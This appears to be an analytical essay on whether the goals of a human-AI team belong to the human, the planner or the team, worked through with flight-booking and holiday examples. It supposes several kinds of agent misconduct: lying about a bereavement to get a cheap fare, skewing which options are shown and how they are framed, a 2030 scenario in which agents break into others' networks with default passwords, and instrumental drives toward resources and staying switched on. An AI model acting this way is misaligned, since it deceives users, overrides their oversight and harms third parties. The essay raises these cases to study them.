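# Whose goals a human-AI team pursues when the AI does the planning

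## The human's objective, the AI's plan and the goal the two pursue

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, such as searching the web, writing code or buying things, without a person approving every step. The person says what she wants and the model works out how to get it. Users of agents hand over both the task and considerable authority over how it gets done, according to *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026). Because the model supplies nearly everything between the request and the result, it is less clear than it used to be whose goal the work serves.

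The economists Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, describe a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent buys a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which she would have wanted to avoid but never ruled out. This could happen without the agent malfunctioning or having goals of its own. Ellis and Huang attribute the problem to the traveller's inability to state her preferences in full. Their experiment on lottery choices tests how well people can convey their preferences to an agent.

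We need four terms to decide whether the human and the AI aimed for the cheapest flight and got it, or aimed for a cheap and bearable flight and missed. The *objective* is what the human asks for, in the words or settings she gives the model. Here she asks for the cheapest flight between two cities, which is narrower than what she wants. The *planner* is the AI model that chooses the means to the objective, whether it buys the ticket itself or only recommends an itinerary. The *means* are the steps, tools and trade-offs the planner chooses, such as which sites to search, which dates to compare and how many hours of waiting to accept to save fifty dollars. The *team* is the human and the planner considered as one system, which does not imply that they are equals or have any fellow feeling.

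A *requirement* is a specific condition that the result must meet, and either party can add one. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) defines a goal as g = (o, R), where o is a desired outcome and R is a set of requirements, each the smallest condition that someone could check on its own. In the paper's example, the outcome is a full-day itinerary for Manhattan and one of the requirements is a rest stop after lunch. For the traveller, o is a ticket to Washington, and R contains only the lowest fare when she presses enter. A sensible planner will add other requirements, such as enough time to change planes, and she would probably be glad of that one. By the time the agent pays, R is longer and she has written only part of it.

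A *tendency* is a consistent pattern in a planner's choices that the objective does not call for. For example, an agent asked to find the cheapest flight has a tendency if it keeps choosing the same airline whenever two fares tie. Choosing the lower of two fares is not a tendency, because the human asked for that.

### Where the planner can change the aim

The traveller left a gap in her objective, and the planner had to fill it. Agents are useful because they can fill such gaps. The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton point out that a driverless taxi would be useless if the rider had to specify every action on the way. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), they describe the general arrangement, in which a human gives the system an end goal and some constraints, and the system develops the means. They add that, for now, the goals of AI systems mostly come from the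 humans who operate them, and the systems are free to choose only sub-goals and plans.

The sub-goals left to the AI can still matter a lot to the human, though. The length of the layover counts as a sub-goal here because the traveller's objective did not mention it, yet it may be most of what she remembers about the trip. Two planners given the same objective will buy different tickets if one takes her time into account and the other ignores it, even though both are following her instructions.

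Now suppose the agent buys nothing and instead shows her three itineraries. These are the *option set*, the plans the planner shows the human, as opposed to all the plans available. If all three have layovers of fifteen hours or more, and the agent has left out a fare forty dollars higher with a three-hour stop, she chooses freely and still ends up in the airport overnight. This matters because many people want the final say. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 US adults across 45 scenarios, respondents' written answers favoured letting the AI do a substantial part of a task while humans kept oversight, approval or the final decision. Approval lets her reject a bad plan she is shown, but it does much less to keep her from missing a good plan the agent leaves out.

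The planner can also leave the list complete but change what the traveller asks for through *framing*, which is how it describes a problem or an option, including what it puts first and what it leaves out. A message that opens with the saving and mentions the layover last may get a different reply from one that opens with the layover. Even a neutral question can change what she asks for. The philosopher Daniel Dennett observed in *True Believers* (1981) that people often cannot say what they want without saying something more specific than they meant. His example is a diner who orders baked beans and is asked by the waiter how many. Once the diner names a number, he has an interest in getting exactly that number. Similarly, if an agent asks the traveller whether she prefers to change planes in Los Angeles or Dallas, her answer becomes a requirement, even though she had no view on Dallas before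 the question.

Kim and colleagues call this indirect influence. A party shapes a goal directly when it creates or changes a requirement, and indirectly when something it does, such as producing a draft or asking a clarifying question, leads the other party to create one. Suppose the traveller sees a draft itinerary with a nineteen-hour stop and asks for the same itinerary with a hotel room. She typed the new requirement herself, but she would not have thought of it without the draft. Anyone who later compares the result with her request will find that they match, because the planner had already influenced the request.

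A survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders, released by the consultancy EY in December 2026, found that 41% of their organisations let AI agents make or approve material business decisions (*Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings*, 2026). This is the consultancy's own figure, and it shows little about who decides what once the work starts.

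Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of what the paper calls planning decisions and 20% of execution decisions. Each instruction from a user led to around ten actions by the agent on average, and occasionally to more than a hundred.

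Anthropic's "planning" covers what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done, so much of it is setting the objective and its requirements. Its "execution" covers the means, such as which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. By these definitions, people mostly keep control of the objective and Claude chooses most of the means, but Claude also makes around 30% of the planning decisions, which is more than one would expect of a mere tool. The figures are based on a model's analysis of transcripts from one product, in sessions where a person was present to object. They exclude agents that never check back with anyone, which Ethan Mollick, in his newsletter One Useful Thing, suspects are becoming the default.

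### What it takes to have a goal

In the ordinary sense, a goal is something in a mind. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from psychology, in which goals are "mental representations of desired future states". The traveller clearly has these. It is debatable whether a language model does, and few people would say the team has a mind beyond those of its members. So using the word in its ordinary sense favours the human before we examine any tickets.

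The traveller's goal is also harder to identify than it first appears. Molinaro and colleagues stress that goals are partly latent, meaning that people pursue things they have never put into words. In earlier research that the paper cites, people often left out objectives they later recognised as important. Goals also come in layers, with a "why" above each one and a "how" below it. If the traveller wants a cheap flight so that she can afford to attend a wedding, a cheap flight with a layover that makes her miss the ceremony meets her objective but defeats its purpose.

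Dennett offered a different sense of the word, one that does not depend on looking inside anything. *Intentional Systems* (1971) starts from a chess computer too complicated for even its designers to predict from its program. An opponent can still predict its moves by crediting it with goals (checkmate, winning pieces), constraints (the rules) and information (the position on the board), then working out the most rational move given all three. Dennett called this the intentional stance. He wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone trying to explain and predict what it does.

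By 1981 he was making a stronger claim, that a system has beliefs and desires in the fullest sense if we can use the stance to predict its behaviour "reliably and voluminously". Adopting the stance is a choice, but whether it works is an objective fact.

Dennett himself raised the worry that this might let in everything, using the lectern in his lecture room as an example. If we credit the lectern with believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there, we correctly predict that it won't move. He replied that everybody already knew what the lectern would do and chose the desire to fit, so the attribution added no predictive power. The same reply rules out one reading of the flight. Someone who looks at the ticket and concludes that the agent wanted to strand the traveller overnight has fitted a desire to a past event, and is no better able to predict what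 the agent will buy next time.

The *effective goal* of a team, in the spirit of Dennett, is the aim that best predicts what the team does across varied circumstances. It may differ from the objective. *Goal attribution* is the claim that a particular system, such as the human, the planner or the team, has a particular goal. A single purchase is weak evidence for such a claim. The traveller's ticket fits "get the lowest fare", "get the lowest fare on the first page of results" and "get the lowest fare from a favoured airline" equally well. These goals would lead to different purchases if a cheaper flight were on the second page or a rival airline undercut the favoured one.

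Varying the circumstances also helps distinguish a mistake from a goal. Suppose the agent misread an arrival date and mistook a twenty-seven-hour layover for a three-hour one. If the date is corrected, it buys a different ticket. Dennett noted in 1971 that predictions from the intentional stance fail where a design has weaknesses or lapses. When that happens, he wrote, people usually first revise their view of what the system knew or how it weighs its goals, and only then question whether it is rational at all. Here, the agent's mistake about the date is enough to explain its choice, so there is no need to assume it wanted a long layover.

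Bias is a harder case because it is predictable. An agent may always choose the top search result, but if the results are shuffled, it chooses whichever is now on top, so it isn't pursuing any particular result. Another agent might favour one airline and, when that airline drops out of the search results, go to the airline's own site, split the journey into two bookings to stay with it and pay more to do so. We can predict these workarounds if we assume that the agent aims to book that airline, but not if we assume only that it has a bias.

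The difference is one of degree, and Dennett gives no cut-off. He thought the intentional stance worked at least a little even on thermostats and lightning. A tendency that persists through enough changes of circumstance therefore counts as part of the effective goal, whether or not anyone intended it. Readers who use "goal" in its ordinary sense will find that too broad, and much of the disagreement over human-AI teams starts with this difference in what counts as a goal.

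The *swap test* looks for such cases by changing the human's objective while keeping the planner, then changing the planner while keeping the objective, to see which change affects the result. For example, a traveller who asked an agent for the cheapest route could ask it for the quickest, then take the original request to a different agent. If the ticket changes with the request but hardly varies between agents, the traveller is setting the goal. If one agent picks the same airline for every request, and other agents choose differently, the planner has brought in an aim of its own or something close to one.

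### Aim, cause and responsibility

What goal the team pursued, what caused the result and who is accountable for it are separate questions. People often confuse them, usually when assigning blame.

Ellis and Huang distinguish three sources of misalignment between an agent and the person it acts for: the two have different preferences, the agent makes a technical error such as a faulty inference, or the person fails to articulate what she prefers. Any of these could have produced the same ticket, and so could a change in the airline's timetable, which can lengthen a layover but has no aims. The ticket alone is not enough to identify the cause, and identifying the cause does not by itself settle what goal the team was pursuing.

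Someone can also be responsible for an outcome they did not aim at. A driver who runs a red light while reading his phone must answer for the crash he causes, though he never aimed at it. Similarly, the company that sells the booking agent might owe the traveller her money back, even if everyone agrees that the only goal involved was hers. Responsibility and aims are not wholly independent, since intentions bear on blame in law and in ordinary life. Still, the model may have caused the overnight layover without aiming at it, and the traveller may have to pay for the layover without its having been her goal.

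The narrower question of whose goal it was has four main answers. The first is that the goal was the human's, because the work began with her objective and everything the planner chose, well or badly, was a means to it. The second is that the goal belongs to whoever makes the plan, because settling the requirements and trade-offs settles what the work is for. The third is that it belongs to the team as a whole, because the two together can steadily pursue something that neither would pursue alone. The fourth is that an observer can legitimately describe the human, the planner or the team, and which of them has the goal depends on what the observer is trying to predict or explain.

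## The view that the goal is the human's

The traveller wanted to get to Washington, and only she was making the trip. For people who hold that the goal was hers, this largely settles whose goal the agent was pursuing. On their view, the agent searched for, compared and paid for tickets to serve her goal, and the ticket with the overnight layover was a poor attempt at that goal rather than a good attempt at a different one.

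Three arguments support this view. The derivation argument is that each step of the plan is there because of the human's objective. The dependence argument is that the plan changes or stops if the human changes or withdraws the objective. The separability argument is that a system can plan without having goals of its own. The first two arguments also apply to the work of an ordinary employee, who has many goals of her own, so they don't show that the human's goal is the only one present. Only that stronger claim needs the separability argument as well.

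### Each step is there because of the objective

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that an action is intentional if it makes sense to ask the person "Why?" about it. Zhang and Varshney (2025), in *Conceptualizing Agency*, illustrate this with a man sketching a robot. He is moving his pencil to draw the robot, and he is drawing the robot to express his enthusiasm for people and AI working together. Asking "Why?" at each step leads from the movement of his hand to the intention behind it.

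We can ask the same questions about the booking. The agent opened a fare-comparison site to find the lowest fare. It looked for the lowest fare because the traveller asked for it, and she asked so that she could afford to go to the wedding. Every reason after the first is hers, and the agent pursued none of these things for its own sake.

The philosopher Sven Nyholm makes a similar point about a small child in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2017). He argues that a child who plays with its toys while a parent watches is acting on its own. If the parent tells the child to rake leaves and watches in the same way, the two are doing something together to serve the parent's goal, even if the child does most of the work. The difference is who started the activity and why. Nyholm thinks an automated car is like the child raking leaves, because the car doesn't decide to go to the grocery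 store.

The chain of reasons can break, though, when an AI does part of the work. Zhang and Varshney imagine that the man has an AI tool draw the robot's arm. If asked why the arm is shaded as it is, he can only say that the AI rendered it that way. Anscombe holds that a person who acts intentionally knows what he is doing and why without observing himself, and the man lacks this knowledge of the shading.

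This is less damaging than it looks, since people often lack that knowledge about parts of what they do with others. Zhang and Varshney themselves describe a ship's crew in a storm, drawing on the philosopher Ben Laurence's account of group action. The captain knows that the ship is making for harbour without watching every rope, and the sailors hauling the ropes rely on the captain's knowledge of what their work is for. If the traveller is like the captain, she doesn't need to know what the agent did on the third page of search results. Zhang and Varshney reject the comparison because they think AI lacks the consciousness needed to give and take reasons as a sailor can. If they are right, the traveller and the agent don't share an intention, but the traveller could still be pursuing her goal, just as a captain with a crew of machines would still be making for harbour.

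### Changing or withdrawing the objective

The agent buys a different ticket if the traveller asks for the quickest flight instead of the cheapest, and it buys nothing if she cancels before it pays. Nyholm's main argument relies on this kind of control. He was answering philosophers who treated automated cars and weapons as acting independently and worried that nobody could fairly be blamed when these machines killed someone.

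Nyholm accepts that even a simple robot can have a basic kind of agency. His example is a robot that moves around a room looking for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket. It counts as a basic agent because it pursues a goal in a way that responds to its surroundings. An automated car does that too, and it also follows traffic rules, but it does so under the authority of people who can stop it, take over from it or update its software. Nyholm requires a responsible agent to be able to understand criticism of its actions and either defend them or change them for a reason, which the car cannot do.

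Military robots fit the same description. Commanding officers set the goals and stop using a robot that doesn't serve those goals. Nyholm concludes that these machines exercise agency only as part of a collaboration that humans initiate, supervise and can end. He leaves largely open whether the user, the company or someone else must answer for the result.

The philosopher Sebastian Köhler (2020) accepts the supervision but denies that there is any collaboration. In *Instrumental Robots*, he applies Michael Bratman's account of what it takes for two agents to do something together. Each must intend that *they* do it, and must intend to do it because of the other's intention and by plans that fit together. Both must also know all this. A passenger in an automated car need only intend to use the car to get home, and the car need only aim to reach the address. Neither has to intend that they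 drive home together. Köhler also considers a version of the account for groups with a chain of command, and finds that it fails for the same reason.

Köhler's alternative is that the human uses the machine as an instrument, much as people use horses to travel and dogs to find drugs. This is a stronger form of the view that the goal is the human's, because it leaves no joint project for the machine to be part of. The machine can still have goals on this view. Köhler thinks AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, plausibly aims to win. He is writing about moral responsibility, but the comparison also applies to goals, since the rider decides the purpose of the journey even though the horse has desires.

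Dependence alone doesn't show that the goal is the human's, because the human and the AI depend on each other. Kropp and Renner, in *Automation, Co-Agency and Responsibility*, observe that a robot cannot act unless people deploy and maintain it, but that people cannot deploy it without the robot and the infrastructure around it. Similarly, the agent would have bought nothing without the traveller, and without the agent she might have given up after an hour of searching. The defender therefore needs the more specific claim that changing the objective changes the result of the work, while changing the planner changes only how that result is reached. This claim predicts the outcome of the swap test, and experiments can show how far results depend on who wrote the instructions.

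The goals may also come from humans other than the user. Nyholm notes that designers and lawmakers, not passengers, set a car's goals for safety and obedience to traffic rules. He says that where the maker keeps monitoring and updating the car, the traveller sets the end and the company determines the means. The same is largely true of a booking agent whose developer has trained it to refuse certain requests or prefer certain sites. A defender of the view can still say that every goal in the system came from some human, but this is a weaker claim than that the goal was the traveller's. The difference would matter to her if the developer had a commercial arrangement with an airline.

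Nyholm limits his argument to machines that people can control, update or at least stop. He accepts that humans might lose control of advanced robots, and that those robots could not then count as collaborating with anyone.

### Planning without goals

A planner with its own goals may get in the way of the human's, just as a horse that wants to go home may cause trouble for a rider who wants to reach the next town. The human's claim to the goal would be more secure if the planner had no goals of its own, and *Decomposing Agency* (Cotton-Barratt and Douglas, 2024) argues that such planners are possible. It divides an agent into four parts: goals, the capacity to act, awareness of the situation and the capacity to plan. Someone making tea wants the tea, has hands and legs, knows where the kettle is and works out that she should go downstairs and put it on. A person has all four parts, but in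 other cases different systems can supply different parts.

In their examples, a coach or therapist supplies planning, while the client has the goal, describes the situation and acts on the advice. ChatGPT can play this role too. A doctor who runs tests and prescribes home treatment supplies awareness of the situation as well as a plan. A company's board plans for a firm that has no mind of its own but has the goal of maximising shareholder value. An employee who builds a website to a client's brief works out how to build it and does the work, without necessarily understanding why the client wanted the site. A doctor treating a patient in a coma supplies everything except the goal, and tries to do what the patient would have wanted.

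Most of these planners are people with goals of their own. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas reply that professional excellence often means setting those goals aside to work for what the client wants. They also point out that people can plan for goals they don't have, as when a homeowner works out how a burglar would get in. In the abstract, planning capacity is a function that takes a situation and a goal as inputs and gives an action as output:

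plan(situation, goal) → action

The goal is something the user feeds in, so the same function could serve a different user with the opposite goal.

This shows that a planner without goals is conceivable, but not that anyone can build a powerful one. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas allow that it may be hard to develop strong general-purpose planning without accidentally including something goal-directed, which could then have ulterior motives. Developers might also insert such motives on purpose. Even a planner without them may have biases, like a friend who would never suggest breaking the law, though they consider these much less worrying. They make no strong claims about how easy such systems would be to build, and in 2024 they judged that AI was not yet strong at general-purpose planning, so existing systems could hardly settle the question. In a review about a year later, one of them wrote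 that the essay raises many more questions than it answers.

An older proposal aims to secure the separation through the AI's design. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which compares several routes, scoring each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another.

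Karnofsky held that tools and agents both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the data. A tool then shows the user that action, its likely results and the alternatives, whereas an agent carries the action out. Wherever programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, they can choose to build a tool. Karnofsky thought it a category error to describe a tool as wanting anything. He granted that one could fit a goal to its behaviour, but said one could do that with any behaviour, which is close to Dennett's point about the lectern.

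On this proposal, the human supplies the measure at the start and makes the choice at the end, so the goal seems clearly hers. But the traveller's agent is not a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because it pays for the ticket. Commenters on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a discussion thread about the proposal, predicted this kind of development. They argued that tools are easy to turn into agents and that speed and convenience would give people strong reasons to do it.

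In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012) questioned whether the measure determines the plan even in a pure tool. He explains that a route-finder doesn't check every possible route. To save time, it may use a method that guarantees only a route within a known factor of the best one. If that factor is 1.5 and the best route takes 100 minutes, the program may return any route of up to 150 minutes, depending on how it searches. For harder problems the gap is wider, and the answer reflects both what the user asked for and what kinds of answer the system can easily generate.

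Yudkowsky also doubted that displaying a plan is a simple last step. If a chess computer recommends moving a pawn and the player asks why, the full answer is a search through billions of sequences of moves. Somebody has to decide what to leave out of a helpful summary, and a program that selects its explanations for their effect on the user is doing more than displaying a result.

None of this gives the route-finder a goal. A program that returns a suboptimal 130-minute route on one map isn't aiming for long journeys, and it may happen to find the best route on another map. But all of this does mean that a person can supply the goal without supplying the plan.

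### What the objective leaves open

The traveller didn't specify layovers, refunds, baggage or departure time, and the agent decided all of them. If two tickets cost the same, her objective explains why the agent bought a ticket but not why it chose that one. The choice between them has to be explained by the planner or the website the agent happened to use.

This is often harmless, because a choice that the objective leaves open need not serve any other aim. A sailor can coil a rope in either direction and still be helping the ship to harbour. The layover is different because the traveller cares about it. A defender of the view can say that the traveller's goal always included more than she asked for, so a planner that allows time to change planes is serving a goal she has.

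That reply affects whether the overnight ticket achieved the traveller's goal. If her goal included a bearable journey, the ticket failed to achieve it, even though it exactly met the objective she typed. If her goal was only what she typed, the ticket achieved it, but also committed her to much that was not part of her goal. The first description seems to me the better account of what she wanted.

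 It keeps the goal hers, at the price of admitting that a plan can meet her objective and still serve her badly.

A planner may also choose means that the human would have refused. Suppose the agent invents a dead relative so that it can claim, in the traveller's name, the airline's reduced fare for the recently bereaved. It does this because she asked for the cheapest flight, so the chain of reasons leads back to her as before, although she would have been appalled. Derivation therefore shows only that a step served something she asked for, not that she accepted it.

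The defender can agree, and say that wanting a cheap ticket is different from wanting a lie. But a goal in Kim and colleagues' sense includes its requirements, and the traveller's presumably included honesty, even if she never thought to write it down. A planner that gets the cheap ticket by lying has achieved a different goal from hers. One such lie may be a mistake, but if the planner lies whenever that would save money, we can predict its purchases better from the goal "the cheapest fare, honestly or not" than from hers.

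Nyholm's supervisor would step in at this point if she was watching. But a traveller who leaves a booking to an agent may see only the receipt. If she never knew there was anything to stop, her ability to stop the agent is little evidence of what she wanted.

### The taxi driver's route

A defender of this view can say that an AI planner is still pursuing the human's goal when it fills gaps in the request badly or chooses means the human doesn't want. Suppose a passenger asks a taxi driver to take her to the railway station, and he takes a poor route through roadworks. She didn't mention the route, and she would have refused it had she known the city, but he is still trying to get her where she asked to go. If someone tells him about the roadworks, he turns off, and if the police have closed a street, he finds another way to the station.

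The reply works well for mistakes, but some detours are deliberate. *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment in Athens in which drivers took passengers who knew less about the best route on significantly longer detours. A driver who was just bad at navigation would take locals equally far out of their way. In New York, *Individual Heterogeneity and Cultural Attitudes in Credence Goods Provision* (Tang, 2020) found that some drivers almost always took detours and the others almost never did.

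When a driver takes a passenger to the station by a longer route than necessary, the passenger's destination still predicts where the ride will end. To predict the route, we have to know something about the driver, such as that he earns more from a longer ride. The pair's effective goal is then something like "reach the station by a longer way than necessary", and the passenger chose only the station.

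Consistency alone doesn't show this, since a driver who always takes the coast road may do so out of habit and switch as soon as a passenger asks for the motorway. The passenger is then still in charge, and the dependence argument holds. The argument fails if the driver agrees to take the motorway, misses the exit and finds a different detour on the next trip. It would also fail if the traveller told her agent to stop favouring one airline and it started ruling out the others because of their baggage terms. An agent has no fare to earn, as a driver does, but an effective goal doesn't require a motive, only a pattern that persists when the human objects.

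The traveller can still switch the agent off, just as the passenger can get out of the taxi. Getting out ends the detour, but it doesn't make the detour one of her goals. Both remedies also depend on noticing that something is wrong, which is hardest for people like the passengers in Athens who didn't know the way.

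## The view that the goal follows whoever makes the plan

The taxi passenger in Athens knew her destination but not the way there. Many requests to an agent are vaguer. Suppose the traveller comes home from Washington and asks an agent to book her a good holiday in October for under $2,000. She has no particular place or kind of holiday in mind. The agent books five days of hiking between mountain huts in Tasmania. Another agent, given the same request, books a beach hotel in Queensland. Both trips are within her budget and plenty of people would enjoy either, but they have almost nothing in common.

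The traveller's request set the budget and the month. On the view that the goal follows whoever makes the plan, the agent chose the goal they were both pursuing when it decided what she would get, rather than just finding a way to something she already wanted.

### Deciding what would count as success

Aristotle seems to rule out this view in *Nicomachean Ethics*. "We deliberate not about ends but about means," he writes, in W. D. Ross's translation. A doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade. Each takes the end for granted and works backwards through the means until he reaches something he can do himself. An AI agent can plan a flight to Washington in the same way.

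Aristotle also says that people who don't trust themselves to decide an important question ask others to deliberate with them. He counts what our friends can do for us among the things we can do, because the action starts with us. This supports the traveller's claim to the goal. But he also says that we wish for ends and choose means. For example, we wish to be healthy, and we choose the acts that will make us healthy. On this account, the traveller wished for a holiday and the agent did nearly all the choosing.

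But nobody can work backwards from "a good holiday" without first deciding what would count as one. Wiggins (1980) points out in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* that the phrase usually translated as "means" is closer to "toward the end", and that something can be toward an end in two ways. It can cause a result that is already settled, as a drug relieves pain, or it can be part of the end, so that having it counts as at least partly achieving the end. If the traveller enjoys the hike in Tasmania, the hike is at least part of the good holiday, not a cause of it.

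The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* gives a simpler example, in which buying watercress is a means to making a salad, while chopping the nuts is part of making it. Similarly, entering a card number is a means to the holiday, but a night in a hut with twenty strangers is part of it, as the overnight layover was part of the trip to Washington.

The title of Kolnai's *Deliberation is of Ends* (1962) directly contradicts Aristotle. According to a note in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Kolnai holds that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. The view about planners requires only that some planning settles part of the end, and that AI planners do some of this planning.

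Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, calls this kind of reasoning specification and defines it as a relation between two ends or norms. It differs from applying a rule by deduction and from finding a means to an end. Nobody could deduce "hike in Tasmania" from "have a good holiday", since a trip to Queensland would also fit that description. The hike is a more specific version of what the traveller asked for.

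Large projects have to go through the same stage. In the 1970s and 1980s, French government bodies and the company Matra Transport spent around half a billion francs on Aramis, a transport system meant to carry each passenger straight to her destination without stops or changes. *Specificationism* (Millgram, 2008) uses it as an example of an attractive goal that was too vague to act on. A supplier could not bid for a part until someone had decided what to build. Whoever made that decision was working out what the goal was, even though the funders had already announced it.

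When the traveller asked for a flight to Washington, the outcome, in Kim and colleagues' terms, excluded every ticket to anywhere else, but "a good holiday" excludes very little. Nearly everything that distinguishes one trip from another is in the requirements. Of these, the traveller set the month and a price limit, and the agent set the place, the company, the amount of walking and the standard of the beds.

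Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, raises the worry that the choice among specifications could be arbitrary, and observes that a person's other ends bear on it. If the traveller had planned the trip herself, she would have thought about her bad knee, her sister in Hobart and how tired she was after the wedding. The agent has no information about these unless she mentions them, so it has to rely on something else, such as what most customers book or what its training happens to favour. The best argument for the view seems to be that the planner writes most of the requirements, using considerations that aren't the traveller's.

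A defender of the human's claim can reply by starting from the idea that reason takes our ends as given and finds ways to achieve them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* traces this idea to David Hume and describes a version that considers all of a person's ends together. On that version, an agent choosing a traveller's holiday is estimating which trip would best serve everything she wants. If she has a bad knee and the agent chooses a hike, it has misjudged what would serve her, whether or not she mentioned the knee.

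This assumes that the traveller already prefers the mountains, prefers the sea, or ranks them equally. Decision theorists call this assumption completeness, and the same encyclopedia entry warns that such axioms may be more questionable than they look. Someone who has barely thought about October may have no ranking at all. If so, even an agent that knew everything about her could not find one, and by choosing Tasmania it would settle a question she had left open.

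### The right to decide and the power to decide

The traveller can still refuse the trip. A cautious agent would show her the plan before paying, and she could tell it to start again. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager may have the right to reverse anything a subordinate does and still let most of it stand, because the subordinate knows more and the manager's own guess would probably be worse.

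An invented example shows how much the two kinds of authority can differ. Suppose the traveller has a 0.2 chance of learning enough about October trips to find her favourite, which is worth 100 to her. The agent has an independent 0.9 chance of learning enough to find the trip it ranks highest, which is worth 60 to her. Staying at home is worth 0. If she learns enough, she picks her favourite. If only the agent does, she accepts its proposal, since 60 is better than 0. If neither does, she stays at home because a trip booked at random might be awful.

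| Who is informed | Chance | What happens | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.18 | She picks her favourite | 100 |
| Only the traveller | 0.02 | She picks her favourite | 100 |
| Only the agent | 0.72 | She accepts the agent's favourite | 60 |
| Neither | 0.08 | She stays at home | 0 |

Her expected value is

0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 60 = 20 + 43.2 = 63.2

She makes the final decision every time, but the agent's choice determines where she goes in 72% of cases. She has good reason to accept proposals she can't check for herself, because her expected value would fall to 20 if she rejected them all.

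To calculate what her right to overrule the agent is worth, suppose the agent books its favourite without asking, and she chooses only when it finds nothing. Her expected value is then 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 56. The right to overrule adds 7.2 to this, all of it from the 18% of cases where both are informed and she replaces the agent's choice with her own.

The case simplifies Aghion and Tirole's model, which also counts the effort each side puts into becoming informed. That effort matters in a firm, where giving a subordinate more real authority encourages initiative but gives up some control. An employee who expects her boss to overrule her may stop looking for good projects. A booking agent presumably searches just as hard whether or not its user overrules it, so this reason for leaving a subordinate alone is weaker when the subordinate is a program. Overload and urgency, which Aghion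 and Tirole include among the things that increase a subordinate's real authority, are stronger reasons here, because people who are overloaded or in a hurry are the sort who hand their holiday planning to an agent.

Insisting that the agent tell her what it knows may not protect her. *Transferable Control*, a later paper that builds on the distinction, describes formal control rights as "vacuous" for someone who lacks the critical information to use them. It adds that a contract can assign the right to decide more easily than it can secure the information, because the informed party can claim to know nothing useful or hand over something useless. Even an agent that isn't devious affects her chance of being informed when it chooses which trips to show her, whereas the calculation fixed that chance at 0.2.

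### Plans that nobody intended

The trips so far are ones a human travel agent might have suggested, but writers on AI safety worry about planners that search much more widely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in reply to proposals like Karnofsky's for AI that only answers questions or displays plans. A programmer who sets up a search gives only a test that a solution has to pass and leaves the computer to find one, whereas in ordinary software the programmer works out the steps the computer will take. If the search is powerful enough, the result may pass the test in a way that nobody foresaw or would have wanted.

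Bostrom gives an example from electronics. Researchers set up an automated search for a circuit that would oscillate, but excluded a component that such circuits normally need. The search produced a design that looked as if it couldn't work. When the researchers examined it, they found that it was a crude radio that used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers. Its output oscillated, as the test required. None of the researchers had intended to build a radio, and it would be odd to say that the search had.

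The example was harmless, but the same thing could happen when someone gives an agent an objective at home. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user in 2030 who accepts an AI's offer to speed up her slow internet connection. After a swarm of agents has worked for twenty minutes, she learns that connectivity can improve by 60%, and she declines to look at the technical details. Three months later, two FBI agents tell her that her home network has been using other people's access points, including a defence contractor's. The AI agents had found weaknesses in those networks and entered default passwords.

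The user had formal authority throughout, and she even turned down a chance to exercise it. The objective of a faster connection explains each step the agents took, but it would be strange to say that she was aiming at unauthorised access to a defence contractor. Arbel and colleagues argue that AIs already have goals of their own, because an AI pursues a task as *it* understands the task and develops sub-goals on the way. Their story doesn't prove that, since a planner with no aim except a faster connection could have done the same thing. But the story does show how much a planner can add to what the pair does while following an ordinary request.

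An AI might add some aims to its plan whatever the request is. Bostrom argues that certain intermediate aims would help with a very wide range of final goals, so a capable agent would be likely to adopt them whichever final goal it had. These include acquiring resources and staying in operation, since a switched-off agent can do little to achieve its goal. Arbel and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they argue that AI agents need money, energy and especially computing power to achieve their goals, because an AI can't run without computing power.

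If this is right, it complicates the swap test. Someone might change the objective from a faster connection to a higher profit, then to a cure for a disease, and find the planner trying to get more computers each time. By that test, getting computers looks like the planner's own aim. An observer who assumed the planner wanted computers would predict its behaviour fairly well without knowing what anyone had asked for.

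But an aim of this kind differs from a preference for one airline, which the traveller's request gave the agent no reason to have. A planner that acquires computers only because they help with the objective should stop when they no longer help. We could test this by giving it a task that extra computing power can't improve, or one where acquiring computers hinders the objective more than it helps. If the planner stops, the human's objective still explains why it acquired them, but if it carries on, the computers have become part of its effective goal.

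The argument applies best to long, open-ended objectives, such as increasing a company's profits over ten years, where more resources nearly always help. An agent booking five days in Tasmania would gain almost nothing from a second data centre, and once it has finished the booking it has no further reason to stay switched on. The argument is also about what capable planners would have reason to do, so measurements are needed to find out how often existing models act this way.

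### Filling a gap without having a goal

An airline's booking form also fills gaps. If the traveller doesn't choose a seat, the form assigns her one at the back of the plane, but nobody thinks the form has the goal of seating her there. If she tossed a coin to choose between Tasmania and Queensland, the coin would settle which holiday she took, though a coin has no goals. So something can settle part of an end without having that end as a goal, however much the result matters to the person affected.

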